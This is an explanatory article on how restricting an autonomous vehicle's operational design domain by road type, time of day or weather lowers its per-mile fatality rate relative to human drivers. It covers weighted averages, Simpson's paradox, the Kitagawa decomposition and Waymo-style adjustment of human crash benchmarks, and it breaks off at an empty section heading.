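# Restricting where and when an autonomous vehicle drives to lower its measured fatality rate

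## Operational design domains and fatality rates

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole job of driving a vehicle under stated conditions. Engineers call those conditions the system's operational design domain (ODD). A company may, for example, limit a system to city streets or to dry roads. Regulators, companies and journalists often judge these systems by deaths per 100 million miles and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers, who drive on nearly every road and at every hour. Some roads, hours and kinds of weather have many more deaths per mile than others, so a company can lower its vehicles' death rate by keeping them out of the more dangerous conditions, even if the vehicles drive no better than before.

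### What an operational design domain is

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), and reserves the term "automated driving system" (ADS) for Levels 3, 4 and 5. An ADS must be able to perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis.

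The iTeh Standards sample of *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) technically equivalent version of J3016, lists what the driving task includes: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include deciding whether, when and where to travel. In a driverless fleet, the operator's staff or software make those decisions by authorising each trip and selecting its route. The miles an automated driving system drives therefore depend on both the conditions its engineers design it to handle and the trips the operator picks within them. A fleet allowed on every street in a city may still spend most of its day in a few districts.

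BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, uses the wording of J3016's 2018 edition to define an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". A note to the entry lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

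Features at Levels 1 to 4 can have a limited ODD. Level 0 has no driving automation to limit. At Level 5 the domain is unlimited, according to ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), which specifies a common format for writing ODDs. ISO intends the format mainly for Levels 3 and 4. Those two levels matter most here because at Levels 1 and 2 a human does part of the driving and supervises the rest.

Level 3 and Level 4 systems differ in what they do at the edge of their operational design domain (ODD). iTeh Standards gives the example of a Level 3 feature that drives in dense freeway traffic. When the traffic clears, the feature has left its ODD and prompts a person in the vehicle to take over. A Level 4 system cannot rely on anyone to take over, so it must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable, stopped state, such as parked on the shoulder with the hazard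 lights on. The system may drive outside its ODD for a short time while it does this.

A system's level does not indicate how wide its domain is. The Level 4 examples in J3016 include a fleet on a closed campus, a ride-hailing car inside a mapped boundary and a feature that drives at high speed on freeways. These operations would face very different risks of a fatal crash. J3016 also imposes no requirements, and SAE calls it descriptive. The developer chooses the domain, subject to the local regulator's requirements.

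ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, lists geography, traffic, speed and roadways as possible restrictions in its summary of J3016. The United Nations framework for automated vehicles calls for manufacturers to document at least road types, geographic area, speed range, weather and day or night operation. A robotaxi operator can keep its cars on surface streets (public roads other than interstates and freeways), inside a mapped boundary and below a chosen speed. It can also take them off the road in fog or heavy rain and close the service during certain hours. Restrictions on light and on hours overlap but are not the same, because six o'clock on a winter evening is dark but most of the traffic is people going home from work.

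The baseline crash rate for a robotaxi service can change as its operating area expands. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for the robotaxi company Waymo, summarises a study by Chen and colleagues of an automated driving system in San Francisco. The system first ran in selected parts of the city, where the baseline rate of police-reported crashes was lower than in the county as a whole. It later covered the entire county as a commercial service. After the commercial launch, the fleet drove more of its miles in denser districts, and the estimated baseline for the fleet's miles was more than 30% above the county's rate.

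The early boundary favoured the system and the later one worked against it, so restricted domains do not always consist of easy miles. However, the San Francisco figures cover police-reported crashes, and a dense district with many low-speed collisions may still have few deaths.

### How to build a fatality rate

A fatality rate is a count of deaths divided by exposure, the amount of driving over which the deaths occurred. The usual unit of exposure is the vehicle mile, one vehicle travelling one mile with any number of people in it or none. Because deaths are rare on this scale, statisticians multiply the result up:

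deaths per 100 million miles = (deaths ÷ vehicle miles) × 100,000,000

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes the national fatality rate. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a count of 36,640 deaths and quarterly mileages that add up to about 3.32 trillion miles. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death for roughly every 91 million miles.

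Both the death count and the mileage in a fatality rate depend on conventions. NHTSA counts a death if it occurs within 30 days of a crash involving a motor vehicle on a public trafficway. The count includes vehicle occupants and people outside vehicles, such as pedestrians. The Federal Highway Administration estimates mileage from traffic volumes. A robotaxi company can log its own miles almost exactly, but it need not publish them. Scanlon and colleagues point out that NHTSA's standing order requires ADS operators to report crashes above set thresholds but not the distance their vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the mandatory reports alone. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, also write that to their knowledge only Waymo had released both crashes and mileage for researchers to download, which outsiders can check.

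Miles are also an imperfect measure of exposure. Scanlon and colleagues apply three criteria from insurance, where actuaries want a measure of exposure to be directly proportional to expected loss, practical to obtain and consistent with past practice. Miles are practical to obtain, and all of the nearly 20 ADS benchmarking studies that the Waymo group has catalogued used them. They do less well on proportionality. If a mile on one road carries five times the risk of a mile on another, doubling a fleet's miles doubles its expected deaths only if the new miles carry the same average risk as the old ones. Scanlon and colleagues list road type, vehicle type, place and time among the characteristics that can distort a comparison of crash rates, and a developer sets several of these when it defines an ODD.

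### Deaths, fatal crashes and involvements

The numerator of a fatality rate can be the number of deaths, fatal crashes, or fatal-crash involvements, and people often confuse the three. A fatal crash is one in which at least one person died. Each vehicle in a fatal crash is one involvement, so a two-vehicle fatal crash counts as two.

Suppose two fleets, A and B, are the only traffic on a road network, and each drives 50 million miles in a year. The only fatal crash that year is a collision between a car from fleet A and a car from fleet B, which kills two people in A's car and one in B's.

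| Count | Whole network, 100 million miles | Fleet A, 50 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3 (3.0 per 100 million miles) | 3 (6.0 per 100 million miles) |
| Fatal crashes | 1 (1.0 per 100 million miles) | 1 (2.0 per 100 million miles) |
| Fatal-crash involvements | 2 (2.0 per 100 million miles) | 1 (2.0 per 100 million miles) |

Fleets A and B drove the same distance and were both involved in the same single crash, so fleet A's rate should equal the network average. It does only when involvements are counted. On the other two counts, A's rate is double the network's, because the whole crash is added to A's record and would also be added to B's.

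Using one count for the fleet and another for everyone else causes worse errors, because the result then reflects the mismatch between the counts rather than how the fleet's cars drive. Fleet A seems a third safer than average if its 2.0 involvements are compared with the network's 3.0 deaths, but twice as dangerous if they are compared with the network's 1.0 fatal crashes.

An analyst could fix the count of deaths by assigning to each fleet only the people who died in its own vehicles. That gives 4.0 for A and 2.0 for B, which average to the network's 3.0. But it leaves out every pedestrian and cyclist killed by a fleet's cars, and it favors robotaxis because they sometimes travel empty. For a single fleet, involvements are usually the soundest of the three measures. The national headline figure is a rate of deaths, so it is not directly comparable with a company's count of fatal crashes,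 even before accounting for where the company's cars drove.

### The current US death rate

The newest national fatality rate is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, for January to June 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release of 10 November 2026, reports this rate and a total of 16,750 deaths. The same months of 2025 had 17,175 deaths, a rate of 1.05.

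The 2025 figure of 1.10 is the better choice for comparison with a fleet that drives all year. The death rate was lower in the first half of the year than in the second in every year from 2014 onwards, according to the quarterly table that accompanies NHTSA's 2025 estimate. In 2025 it was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two. A fleet that operated only from January to June would therefore have an advantage of about 5% over the full-year human rate because of the time of year alone.

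Both figures are projections, and NHTSA will revise them as police reports come in. Past revisions have been small. In December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues used a rate of 1.20 for 2024, and NHTSA's later figure for that year is 1.19. NHTSA's figures differ more from those of the National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit that keeps its own count. NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the six months in which NHTSA finds 1.02. Anyone who compares NSC's human rate with a fleet rate calculated under NHTSA's rules risks introducing a discrepancy of nearly 10%.

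The national rate also averages over very different places. NHTSA's state estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Rhode Island's rate is based on only 37 deaths and may vary considerably from year to year, but Massachusetts, with 352 deaths, is not far above it at 0.57. California's rate is 1.11 and Arizona's is 1.50. These differences cannot be attributed to the roads alone, since the states also differ in who drives, how fast and in what vehicles. Still, the national rate of 1.10 is a poor estimate of the human death rate in any particular place, especially on the streets and at the hours that a robotaxi service covers.

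### What the dispute is about

Defenders of restricted domains and people who distrust the resulting statistics are often both right about the facts. A restriction keeps a system away from conditions it cannot yet handle, as a careful engineer would want. It can also exclude the miles on which deaths are most frequent, which makes it misleading to compare the system's fatality rate with that of human drivers in general.

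The disagreement can be split into two questions. The first is whether the operation is safe, which depends on how the vehicles behave on the roads they use, including when conditions change and they reach the edge of the domain. The second is whether the comparison with human drivers is fair, which depends on whether the human figure covers similar roads and hours (researchers call such a figure a matched benchmark) and counts the same events over the same period.

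Whether a vehicle is safe is a separate question from whether its fatality rate has been compared fairly with that of human drivers. A shuttle that circles a closed campus at walking pace may be very safe, but it would still be unfair to compare it with a national rate that includes rural highways at night. An analyst could also match a robotaxi fleet to human drivers by street and hour and find that the fleet kills more people than they do.

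## How leaving out dangerous conditions lowers a per-mile rate

A fleet's fatality rate per mile is the average of its rates in different driving conditions, weighted by the miles it drives in each.

### The overall rate as a weighted average

Suppose an analyst sorts every mile a fleet drives into one of several conditions, such as "city street, day, dry" or "rural highway, night, rain". The fleet's overall death rate is then

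R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … = Σ wᵢrᵢ

where rᵢ is the number of deaths per 100 million miles in condition i and wᵢ is the share of the fleet's miles in that condition. The shares add up to 1, and together they make up the fleet's condition mix.

Take an invented example with only two conditions. Human drivers do 60% of their miles in easy conditions, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and 40% in hard conditions, with 2.0. Their overall rate is

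0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.10

Now suppose the same people stop driving in hard conditions. All their miles are now easy ones, so the overall rate drops 55%, from 1.10 to 0.5. They drive no better than before, and each kind of mile is as dangerous as it was.

With more than two conditions, the result also depends on how the fleet divides its remaining miles. If it drops condition k and keeps the others in the same proportions as before, the new rate is

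R′ = (R − wₖrₖ) ÷ (1 − wₖ)

If a fleet stops driving in a condition whose fatality rate per mile, rₖ, is higher than the fleet's average, R, the new average, R′, is lower than R. Leaving out a condition that is safer than average raises the rate.

### A worse driver with a lower rate

An ADS can be worse than human drivers in every condition and still have a lower overall rate. Suppose an ADS has 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles in easy conditions, 20% more than the human drivers in the example, and would have 3.0 in hard conditions, 50% more than they do. Its developer sensibly allows it to drive only in easy conditions, so its overall rate is 0.6.

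| Deaths per 100 million miles | Easy | Hard | Miles driven (easy / hard) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 0.5 | 2.0 | 60% / 40% | 1.10 |
| ADS, easy miles only | 0.6 | none driven | 100% / 0% | 0.60 |
| ADS, if it drove the human mix | 0.6 | 3.0 | 60% / 40% | 1.56 |

The ADS's measured rate of 0.60 is 45% below the human average. If the system drove in the same mix of conditions as people do, its rate would be 1.56, or 42% above that average. Statisticians call this recalculation standardisation.

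The 0.60 is still correct for the miles the fleet drove. Over a billion easy miles, the fleet would cause about 6 deaths. Human drivers, whose rate in easy conditions is 0.5, would cause about 5 on the same miles. A company that instead applied the human average of 1.10 would expect 11 deaths from human drivers and could wrongly claim to have prevented 5.

An analyst can standardise to either mix of driving conditions. Applying the human mix to the ADS gives 1.56, but this requires the ADS's rate in hard conditions, which can't be measured for a fleet that never drives in them. Applying the ADS's mix to human drivers gives 0.5 and requires only human data. Researchers who compare robotaxis with people usually use the second method, reweighting the human rate to the streets where the fleet drives.

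### Splitting the gap into driving and condition mix

The ADS's rate is 0.50 lower than the human average, and an analyst can work out how much of that gap comes from driving and how much from the condition mix:

R(ADS) − R(human) = Σ wᵢ(ADS) × [rᵢ(ADS) − rᵢ(human)] + Σ [wᵢ(ADS) − wᵢ(human)] × rᵢ(human)

The first sum compares the two drivers condition by condition, on the miles that the ADS actually drives. The second sum leaves the ADS's driving out altogether. It measures how much the human rate would change if people drove where the ADS drives. With the numbers from the example:

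- Driving: 1.0 × (0.6 − 0.5) + 0 × (3.0 − 2.0) = +0.10
- Condition mix: (1.0 − 0.6) × 0.5 + (0 − 0.4) × 2.0 = 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60

The ADS's driving raises its fatality rate by 0.10 relative to human drivers, and its easier mix of driving conditions lowers it by 0.60. The net difference is −0.50, so the ADS's apparent advantage comes entirely from the easier conditions.

Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition, after Evelyn Kitagawa, who published the method in 1955 to explain differences between the death rates of populations with different age structures. An old population can have a higher death rate than a young one even if its death rate is lower at every age. Here, miles take the place of people, and driving conditions take the place of ages.

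The split depends on which mix and which rates the analyst uses as weights. Kitagawa's best-known formula uses the average of the two groups' mixes and the average of their rates, which in the example gives +0.28 for driving and −0.78 for condition mix. These also add up to −0.50, but the driving part is larger because the formula gives some weight to hard miles, where the ADS is much worse. The averaged version treats the two groups alike, which is an advantage when both have driven in every condition. It can't be calculated for a fleet that has stayed out of hard conditions, because it requires the fleet's rate in those conditions, which is 3.0 in the example but which nobody has measured. The version that yields +0.10 and −0.60 multiplies that unknown rate by zero, so an analyst can calculate it from existing records.

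The mix component also contains only the human death rates in each condition, so an analyst can work out how far a restriction biases a comparison with the human average without knowing how well the ADS drives.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call the reversal in the example Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. One group does worse than another in every category but better when the categories are combined. This can happen only if the two groups are spread differently across the categories. If the ADS and human drivers drove the same share of their miles in each condition, an ADS with a higher fatality rate in every condition would also have a higher rate overall.

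The reversal can occur even if the fleet drives some miles in hard conditions. If 5% of the ADS's miles were hard, its overall rate would be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.72, still 35% below the human average. Its rate would reach the human average of 1.10 only if hard miles made up about 21% of its total, roughly half the share for human drivers.

A fleet that drives 5% of its miles in hard conditions is easier to check than one that avoids them entirely. Given enough miles, an analyst can sort its record by condition and see that it does worse than human drivers on both easy and hard miles. If the fleet never drives in hard conditions, the analyst can still find that the ADS is worse on easy miles but has no data on hard ones. The records therefore can't show the full paradox of a fleet that does worse than human drivers in both conditions but has a low overall rate.

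Standardising by the wrong conditions can leave the reversal in place. If an analyst matches a fleet to human drivers by road type but the fleet avoids driving at night, the reversal can remain within each road type, because the r for "city streets" is itself a weighted average over day and night, wet and dry.

### Human death rates by type of road

The size of the effect depends on how much death rates vary between driving conditions. The best US figures are for types of road, because the government counts both deaths and miles driven on each type.

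NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026) reports that in 2024 there were 1.56 deaths per 100 million miles on rural roads, 1.01 on urban roads, and 1.19 nationally. Rural roads accounted for 31% of the miles driven and 41% of the deaths. If Americans had driven only on urban roads and the death rate on those roads had stayed the same, the national rate would have been 15% lower.

The gap between rural and urban fatality rates has narrowed. In 2015 the rural rate was 1.92 deaths per 100 million miles and the urban rate was 0.81, so leaving out rural miles would have cut the national rate of 1.15 by 30%. Over the next nine years the rural rate fell by 19% and the urban rate rose by 25%. The national rate hardly changed because the urban rise, though smaller in absolute terms, applied to 69% of miles. A company that relies on an old rule of thumb about rural danger will therefore overestimate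 how much avoiding rural roads lowers its fatality rate.

The difference between freeways and other roads is larger. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) classifies roads by function. Arterials carry through traffic over longer distances, local roads give access to homes and businesses, and collectors link the two. Interstates and other freeways are the top tier of arterials. Dividing FHWA's 2022 death counts by the mileages in its *Annual Vehicle-Miles of Travel, 1980-2023* gives a death rate for each class.

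| Deaths per 100 million miles, 2022 | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Interstates | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Other freeways and expressways | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Other principal arterials | 2.04 | 1.85 |
| Minor arterials | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Major collectors | 2.36 | 1.32 |
| Minor collectors | 2.17 | 1.50 |
| Local roads | 1.56 | 0.76 |
| All classes | 1.67 | 1.15 |

Overall, freeways had 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles and surface streets had 1.67, 2.5 times the freeway rate. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) reports a ratio of 2.7 for 2023. Freeway traffic is faster, but freeways have no intersections, barriers usually separate the two directions, and few people walk or cycle on them.

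Rural interstates also have a higher death rate than urban ones. FHWA's *Persons Fatally Injured in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2026) counts 1,783 deaths on rural interstates in 2024 and 3,095 on urban ones. Using the mileages in FHWA's *Our Nation's Highways* (2026), that is 0.66 deaths per 100 million miles on rural interstates and 0.53 on urban ones.

In cities, the most dangerous roads per mile are principal arterials other than freeways, which are wide through roads, often with several lanes, traffic lights and shops. Their rate of 1.85 is more than twice the 0.76 of urban local streets. The figure for local streets is probably the least certain in the table, because FHWA relies on state highway agencies' estimates of mileage, and traffic on millions of small streets is hard to estimate. Even so, only a very large error would close the gap.

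The table matters for robotaxis because a mapped service area can leave out particular streets. Human drivers have a death rate 43% lower on urban local streets than on all roads combined. A fleet that drove only on those streets, as well as the average person does there, would therefore appear 43% safer than human drivers overall. This is close to the 45% in the invented example, though a taxi service that avoided every large road could not take many passengers where they want to go.

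### Day and night

NHTSA counts deaths by hour, but FHWA's annual mileage tables sort travel by class of road, not by hour. Calculating a nighttime death rate per mile therefore requires an estimate of the miles driven at night.

The deaths split almost evenly. Of the 2024 deaths for which NHTSA gives both the hour and whether the road was rural or urban, 54% occurred between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. Americans drive much less in those twelve hours than in the other twelve. In FHWA's traffic counts, weekday travel on urban interstates peaks between 7 and 8 in the morning and again between 4 and 5 in the afternoon, and weekend travel peaks around the middle of the day. The rate per mile is therefore higher at night, and how much higher depends on the share of miles:

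- If a quarter of all miles fall between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., the night rate is 3.5 times the day rate.
- If a third of them do, it is 2.3 times the day rate.

Under the first assumption, people would have had about 2.6 deaths per 100 million miles at night in 2024 and 0.73 during the day. If a fleet drove just as people do, but only during the day, its rate would be 38% below the national average under the first assumption and 31% below under the second. Both reductions are at least twice the 15% from leaving out every rural road.

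Not driving at night lowers the rate more in cities, where 59% of deaths with a known hour occurred at night, compared with 46% in rural areas. If a quarter of urban miles are driven at night, human drivers on urban roads by day had a death rate of about 0.55 in 2024, 54% below the national rate. If a third are, the rate was about 0.61, or 48% below. A fleet that drove only in cities by day could therefore report about half the national death rate while driving no more safely than the human drivers around it.

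In 2024, 49% of the deaths occurred in the dark, 45% in daylight, and most of the rest at dawn or dusk. Of the deaths in the dark, 88% of those in rural areas were on unlit roads, compared with 36% of those in urban areas. A rule against driving on unlit roads would therefore exclude most rural deaths in the dark but keep most urban ones.

Some of the risk at night comes from human drivers rather than the time of day. NHTSA classes 31% of night-time deaths as speeding-related, compared with 26% of daytime deaths in rural areas and 27% in urban ones. Drinking presumably matters more, since drunk drivers were involved in 30% of all deaths and people drink mostly in the evening. An ADS cannot drive drunk, and its developer can stop it from speeding. Driving at night may therefore be much less dangerous for an ADS than for people, or more dangerous if its sensors work badly in the dark.

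Excluding night driving lowers the developer's own rate only if the ADS is worse at night than by day. But the human average still includes the night, with its drunk and speeding drivers, so the comparison is biased towards the fleet either way. In the decomposition, the condition-mix component is large and negative even if the ADS drives equally well at all hours.

### Rain and snow

Weather restrictions are common in operational design domains, but nationally they cannot make a large difference to the death rate, because most deaths occur in clear or cloudy weather. According to NHTSA, 85% of rural deaths and 89% of urban deaths in 2024 occurred in those conditions. Rain was present in 7% of deaths in both rural and urban areas, and snow or sleet in 2% of rural deaths and 1% of urban ones. The weather was something else or unknown in 6% of rural deaths and 4% of urban ones.

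Like the figures for hours of the day, the 7% for rain is a share of deaths, not a rate per mile. To compare rain with average driving, an analyst would also need the share of miles driven in the rain. If that share is 3%, a mile in the rain is 2.3 times as deadly as the average mile. If it is 7%, rain makes no difference. If it is 10%, rain is safer than average, which could happen if people slow down enough.

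The shares of deaths are still enough to limit how much a weather rule can achieve. Let D be the share of deaths in the condition that a fleet leaves out, and w the share of miles. The rate changes by the factor

R′ ÷ R = (1 − D) ÷ (1 − w)

This is the earlier formula for R′ in another form. The numerator is the share of deaths that remain, and the denominator is the share of miles that remain. The denominator cannot be larger than 1, so the factor cannot be smaller than 1 − D, which means a restriction cannot lower the average by more than the share of deaths it removes. Rain, snow and sleet together account for about 9% of deaths in which police recorded the weather, so leaving them all out lowers the national human rate by about 9% at most. If 3% of miles are driven in rain, leaving out rain alone lowers the rate by about 4%.

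A national share is a poor guide to any particular city. The 1% of urban deaths in snow is an average across places with months of snow and places with none, so a fleet in a snowy city might gain more from a rule against driving in snow. A weather rule may also be important for safety even if it has little effect on the human average. If an ADS cannot detect pedestrians in heavy rain, its fatality rate in those conditions could be many times the human rate, and keeping it off the road then could prevent most of the deaths it would otherwise cause.

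### A condition's rate and its share of deaths

How much a restriction lowers the fatality rate depends on both how dangerous the excluded condition is per mile and how much people drive in it. A condition can be very dangerous per mile but contribute few deaths because people seldom drive in it.

In 2022, rural minor collectors, the small roads that link farms and villages to larger roads, had 2.17 deaths per 100 million miles. Urban principal arterials other than freeways had 1.85. Leaving out the urban arterials would still lower the national rate more, by 7% compared with about 1% for the rural roads, because the urban arterials carried 14% of all miles and the rural roads carried only 1.4%.

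The table below applies the formula for R′ ÷ R to a range of restrictions. The rows for roads use the 2022 figures and leave out deaths on roads of unknown class, which make up less than 1% of the total. The rows for hours and weather use 2024 deaths.

| Left out | Share of miles | Share of deaths | Change in the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. | 25% (assumed) | 54% | −38% |
| Rural roads | 32% | 41% | −13% |
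| Urban principal arterials, except freeways | 14% | 20% | −7% |
| Rain, snow and sleet | unknown | 9% | −9% at most |
| Rural minor collectors | 1.4% | 2.4% | −1% |
| Freeways | 35% | 18% | +27% |
| Rural roads and freeways | 57% | 53% | +11% |

Not driving at night lowers the per-mile fatality rate by far the most, because it removes more than half of the deaths but far less than half of the miles. This holds even if the assumed share of miles driven at night is somewhat too low. Avoiding rural roads has the next largest effect. Avoiding bad weather has a small effect nationally because most road deaths happen in good weather.

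The effects of two restrictions do not simply add up, because the conditions overlap. In 2024, leaving out rural roads would have lowered the rate by 15%, and leaving out night driving would have lowered it by 38%. If the two were unrelated, both together would have lowered it by 48%. On the same assumption about night-time miles, they would have lowered it by 54%, because a larger share of urban deaths than of rural deaths occurs at night, so leaving out night driving lowers the urban rate more.

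Speed limits are hard to include in the table because a rate for fast roads would require data on miles driven by posted limit. NHTSA's counts suggest that avoiding roads with high limits would exclude fewer fatal crashes in cities than one might expect. In 2024, 66% of drivers in urban fatal crashes were on roads with a posted limit of 50 mph or less, while 72% of those in rural fatal crashes were on roads with a limit of 55 mph or more. A fleet that stayed on urban roads posted at 50 mph or less would avoid the roads where about a third of those urban drivers were travelling, but it would also avoid most freeways, which are the safest roads per mile.

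### When a restriction raises the rate

Robotaxi companies began on surface streets in cities, and the vast majority of automated miles were still driven there when Scanlon and colleagues wrote in 2025. A fleet that stays on these streets avoids both rural roads and freeways. Excluding rural roads lowers human drivers' fatality rate from 1.32 to 1.15, at 2022 figures, but also excluding urban freeways, where the rate is only 0.63, raises it to 1.46.

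Human drivers on urban surface streets have a death rate about 11% higher than human drivers on all roads. If only road type is considered, comparing robotaxis with the national average is therefore slightly unfair to the robotaxis. Scanlon and colleagues warn that, for crash rates in general, an all-roads benchmark understates the safety benefit of a fleet on surface streets and substantially overstates that of a fleet on freeways. Their employer, Waymo, benefits from the first claim, but government figures for deaths support both.

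It follows that a company can lower its death rate by widening its operational design domain. Take a fleet that drives just as people do and starts on urban surface streets, with a rate of 1.46. If it adds urban freeways until they make up 40% of its miles, its rate falls to

0.6 × 1.46 + 0.4 × 0.63 = 1.13

This 23% fall involves no improvement in driving, but outsiders could easily mistake it for progress. Anyone who tracks a fleet's rate from year to year has to allow for changes in its mix of driving conditions, as well as for differences between that mix and the one human drivers face.

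The size of the freeway effect varies between cities. Scanlon and colleagues compared fatal-crash involvements per mile for passenger vehicles in five urban areas in 2023. The rate on surface streets was 1.2 to 5.3 times the freeway rate, depending on the area. Atlanta's freeway rate was 2.8 times Phoenix's. Some of this variation may be chance, since each area has few fatal crashes in a year, but it is too large to apply the national ratio reliably to a single city.

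### Crashes and deaths can point in opposite directions

A condition's death rate is the product of two other numbers:

deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

*Quick Facts 2024*, NHTSA's summary of national crash data, lists 6.18 million police-reported crashes and 39,254 deaths. That is about 187 crashes per 100 million miles and 6.4 deaths per thousand crashes, which multiply to 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. Two places can have the same death rate but very different crash rates, and a restriction that lowers crashes per mile can raise deaths per crash, or the reverse.

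Dense traffic raises the number of crashes per mile. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Statewide Traffic Crash Rates* gives 151 crashes per 100 million miles on urban interstates in 2023 and 51 on rural ones. The urban rate is also more than twice the rural rate on every other highway system it lists. Yet the national death rate in 2022 was slightly lower on urban interstates than on rural ones, at 0.63 deaths per 100 million miles against 0.74. If Texas resembles the rest of the country, a crash on a rural interstate there causes, on average, about three and a half times as many deaths as a crash on an urban one. This estimate is rough because it combines one state's crashes with the whole country's deaths, but the difference is too large for that to explain it.

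Rural and urban crashes also differ in kind. According to NHTSA, 63% of rural deaths occur in crashes where a vehicle left its lane or the road, compared with 36% of urban deaths. These vehicles often hit a tree or an oncoming car. City traffic produces many low-speed rear-end collisions, few of which kill anyone. Even on freeways, where speeds are higher, Scanlon and colleagues found that rear-end collisions made up 45% to 53% of police-reported crashes but only 9% to 23% of fatal ones. Pedestrian, single-vehicle and head-on crashes made up a larger share of fatal crashes than of police-reported ones.

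A fleet in a dense district may face a mix of driving conditions with a higher crash rate than average but a lower death rate. An analyst comparing deaths has to recalculate the effect of that mix using death rates, and cannot reuse an adjustment based on crashes, such as the 30% in the San Francisco study.

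## Adjusting the human benchmark to the same conditions

Waymo's researchers have published the most detailed example of adjusting the human rate to a fleet's driving conditions. They choose an outcome to count, restrict the human data to similar places, vehicles and roads, correct for unreported crashes, and reweight the result by where the fleet drives. Some of these steps change the human rate by a third or more.

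### Choosing what to count

*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) uses crash and mileage records from 2022 to calculate human crash rates for three counties with driverless fleets: San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa, which contains Phoenix. It gives rates for seven outcomes, from any property damage to a death.

Minor outcomes are hard to compare because reporting rules differ. An ADS operator must report any contact that causes damage. Human drivers need to report a crash to the police only above $1,000 of damage in California and above $300 in Arizona. In Pennsylvania, the threshold is a vehicle being towed from the scene. Towing is also an uneven measure, because a robotaxi may need a tow for one broken sensor when a person could have driven the same car home. Scanlon and colleagues advise against using towing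 as a measure and prefer airbag deployments, serious injuries and deaths.

The definition of "serious injury or worse" also has to match between the human and Waymo data. For human drivers, the researchers count crashes in which police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. For its own fleet, Waymo requests the police report for each crash that it reported to NHTSA as serious or fatal, and counts the crash if the police recorded either outcome. If the report does not arrive before publication, Waymo marks the outcome as unknown, so late reports could make a recent count slightly too low. The count could also miss crashes that Waymo reported as moderate but the police rated as incapacitating, because Waymo would not have requested those reports.

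The units must also match, so the human rate has to count vehicles in crashes. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve 1.78 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would make the human rate 44% too low. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon and colleagues report that five benchmark studies from 2015 to 2018 made this mistake. All five also used national data for every kind of vehicle and road.

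### Restricting the human data

The researchers next discard human crashes and miles that have no counterpart in the fleet's driving. They exclude heavy trucks and motorcycles because robotaxis are passenger cars, and freeways because driverless services then ran only on surface streets. The table shows the rate of police-reported crashes at each step, with the first row calculated from the paper's counts.

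| Per million miles, 2022 | United States | Maricopa | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, all vehicles and roads | 1.86 | 2.00 | 2.59 | 1.45 |
| Vehicles in crashes, all vehicles and roads | 3.29 | 3.91 | 4.24 | 2.63 |
| Passenger vehicles in crashes, all roads | 3.43 | 3.93 | 4.39 | 2.81 |
| Passenger vehicles in crashes, surface streets | 4.10 | 4.31 | 5.86 | 3.39 |

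In San Francisco, the human rate more than doubles from the first row to the last, although all the crashes come from the same year of police records. Changing the unit accounts for most of the increase. Leaving out freeways adds another 33% in San Francisco but only 10% in Maricopa. Vehicle type makes little difference anywhere. The California figures may still be too low, because some police agencies there do not pass on all their reports of crashes without injuries.

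A fleet that begins to use freeways also needs a freeway benchmark for each city, because human crash rates differ between cities. Human drivers have 2.4 injury crashes per million miles on Atlanta's freeways and 0.7 on Phoenix's. An analyst can either compare the fleet with human drivers separately on freeways and on other roads, or weight the human rates by the fleet's share of miles on each.

### Correcting for unreported crashes

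If a fraction u of human crashes never reaches the police, the corrected rate is

corrected rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − u)

NHTSA's researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Dividing a police-reported rate by 0.68 corrects for the missing crashes and raises the rate by 47%. For San Francisco, Scanlon and colleagues raise the injury rate from 3.98 to 5.82 per million miles. This increase is slightly less than 47% because they assume that police know of every fatal crash.

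The correction is much less certain for minor crashes. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported, while a study that recorded people's driving with cameras and sensors put the share at 84%. San Francisco's rate for crashes with any damage or injury is 10.5 per million miles using the first figure and 17.6 using the second. A fleet with 14 such crashes per million miles could therefore look either a third worse than human drivers or a fifth better.

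The injury correction is a national estimate, but reporting varies from place to place, and some of the data behind the

 estimate is more than a decade old. Scanlon and colleagues recommend giving results both with and without the correction.

The benchmark for serious injuries includes no correction for underreporting, so the human rate is probably too low. When San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records, it found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists. The hospital and the police define severe injury differently, so these shares cannot be used directly in the formula, but they suggest that the benchmark favours human drivers over the fleet.

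### Reweighting by where the fleet drives

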